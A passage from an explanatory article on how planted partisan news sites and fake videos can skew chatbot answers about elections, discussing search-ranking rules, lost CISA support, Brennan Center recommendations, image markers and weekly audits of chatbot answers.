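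Leaving the results unfiltered favours whoever publishes the most pages that match voters' questions, and asking an outside firm to rate news sites only hands the decision to that firm. Companies therefore have to choose between rules, and rules about conduct are easier to defend than rules about content. A company could demote any site that calls itself a newspaper, hides its owner and covers a single candidate. That rule would apply to the Beacon and to a Republican copy of it, but not to an openly partisan blog.

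Even a rule like that will catch some genuine newsrooms. Small local outlets are often new, have few links from other sites, use cheap templates and say little about who owns them. In a hypothetical example, a search engine covers 10,000 genuine local news sites and 100 planted ones, and a filter catches 90 percent of the planted sites but wrongly flags 2 percent of the genuine ones. It removes 90 planted sites and 200 genuine ones, so 69 percent of the sites it removes are genuine. The filter is fairly accurate by most standards, but it removes more genuine sites than planted ones because there are so many more of them.

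Burying those newsrooms would also create new data voids, since they may be the only ones reporting on a council race. So a company should probably publish its criteria, let sites appeal, and have people review what the filter flags before acting on it. Google has done less with VisionHeight's network. As long as the policy Google enforced is unknown, nobody can check whether it would treat a network supporting Republicans the same way.

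### What public bodies can do

State and local governments run American elections, but after 2016 they came to rely on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for training, free security services and warnings about threats. Norden told Hendrix that the federal government had removed much of that support over the previous year and a half. Euromaidan Press, citing the technology news site The Register, says that Kristi Noem significantly cut the agency's work on election disinformation when she was homeland security secretary.

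Restoring the budget might not be enough to bring the service back. Norden said many election officials would no longer accept federal help, partly because the administration has made false statements about elections and partly because the people they used to work with have left. Many states have tried to make up for the loss themselves.

CISA at full strength probably wouldn't have done much about the Kalamazoo Beacon. A federal agency that investigated websites for praising opposition candidates would raise obvious problems. The agency's lost capacity matters more for foreign fakes and false claims about voting. One day after a fake video of someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania spread in October 2024, CISA and two other federal bodies attributed it to Russian actors. A statement like that gives chatbots something authoritative to retrieve. In the Talarico case, a private company,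 Graphika, provided the attribution about as quickly, but it is unlikely to do the same for a rumour about one county's drop boxes.

The Brennan Center addresses its recommendations to technology companies, courts and lawmakers. Norden's main advice for the companies is to work with fact-checkers and civil society groups, send users to such sources for election information, and have chatbots show more humility. Half of all the responses his team collected contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, which supports the last point. He said the center contacted all the major AI companies when it published the brief, and that those that had responded were receptive.

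He also wants AI companies to mark generated images in a way that other companies' tools can read. A California law in force since 2 August requires a hidden marker but doesn't require it to work across products. A marker that did would help a voter who asks one chatbot about a picture made with another, but it wouldn't address planted text.

The center recommends that voters check claims with election offices and independent fact-checkers, and be sceptical of scandalous stories that surface just before an election. This is good advice for the Talarico video, but it would help less against the Beacon, because "most detailed published affordability plan" is not a scandalous claim and gives voters no reason to question it.

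The companies' earlier promises show the risk of relying on voluntary action. Before the 2024 election, many of them signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content. The Brennan Center had to use the companies' own reporting to assess how well they had kept their commitments. Norden told Hendrix that the accord's website seems to have disappeared.

It is unclear whether any regulator has acted against planted websites. Bot Mutiny's account of VisionHeight's network, published three days before the vote, mentions no official inquiry. Brazil's electoral court fined Meta, but for disobeying an order about the company's own platforms. The Federal Election Commission can demand records that journalists can't, including from a company that sold the domain names. However, the operator may have broken no law because of gaps in the disclosure rules. The commission's cases are also slow, and the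 dispute over Correct the Record's work in the 2016 campaign was still before an appeals court in 2024.

### Planning for failure

Every defence above has a known way around it, which supports the recommendation by Transformer's expert to build resilience. For chatbots, that would mean companies and officials also prepare to find failures quickly and limit the damage.

American voting equipment is a good model. Fifteen years ago, many voting systems kept no paper record. Norden says that virtually every vote outside Louisiana now has one, and officials audit the machines' counts against those records. The paper lets officials discover a machine failure and recover the right result, though it doesn't prevent the failure.

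Regular independent testing would be the equivalent of an audit for chatbots. Gardner's project covered 63 races and found substantial differences between products and between answers in English and Spanish. A state could run a much smaller test by asking six chatbots 50 questions about its own ballot, in both languages, every week for seven weeks. If it saved all 4,200 answers and their links, it would have enough data to notice when an unknown site suddenly became a common source.

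The company would then need a contact whom the state can call, and a deadline. Norden isn't sure that technology firms communicate any better with election officials than they used to. The officials are better prepared than they were and have closer ties to police, state IT departments and emergency managers, but they are stretched. About 30 percent tell the Brennan Center that they have been threatened, harassed or abused because of their work.

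Companies could go further and issue corrections. If a chatbot keeps a user's history, it could tell the user that an earlier answer relied on a site the company no longer trusts. Unlike a newspaper, which publishes corrections for all its readers, a chatbot could reach only the people who saw the mistake. The company would have to search stored conversations about politics to find them, which many users would dislike. A badly worded notice shortly before an election could itself influence votes.

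If someone measures how long companies take to fix a problem after learning about it, a focus on resilience needn't give them an excuse to neglect prevention. By that standard, OpenAI failed at least as much in its response to the Beacon as in prevention.

The comparison with paper ballots also has a limit, because a recount doesn't let people who voted after reading a false answer change their votes. Even a correction two days after the Talarico video appeared would have come too late for some early voters in Texas.
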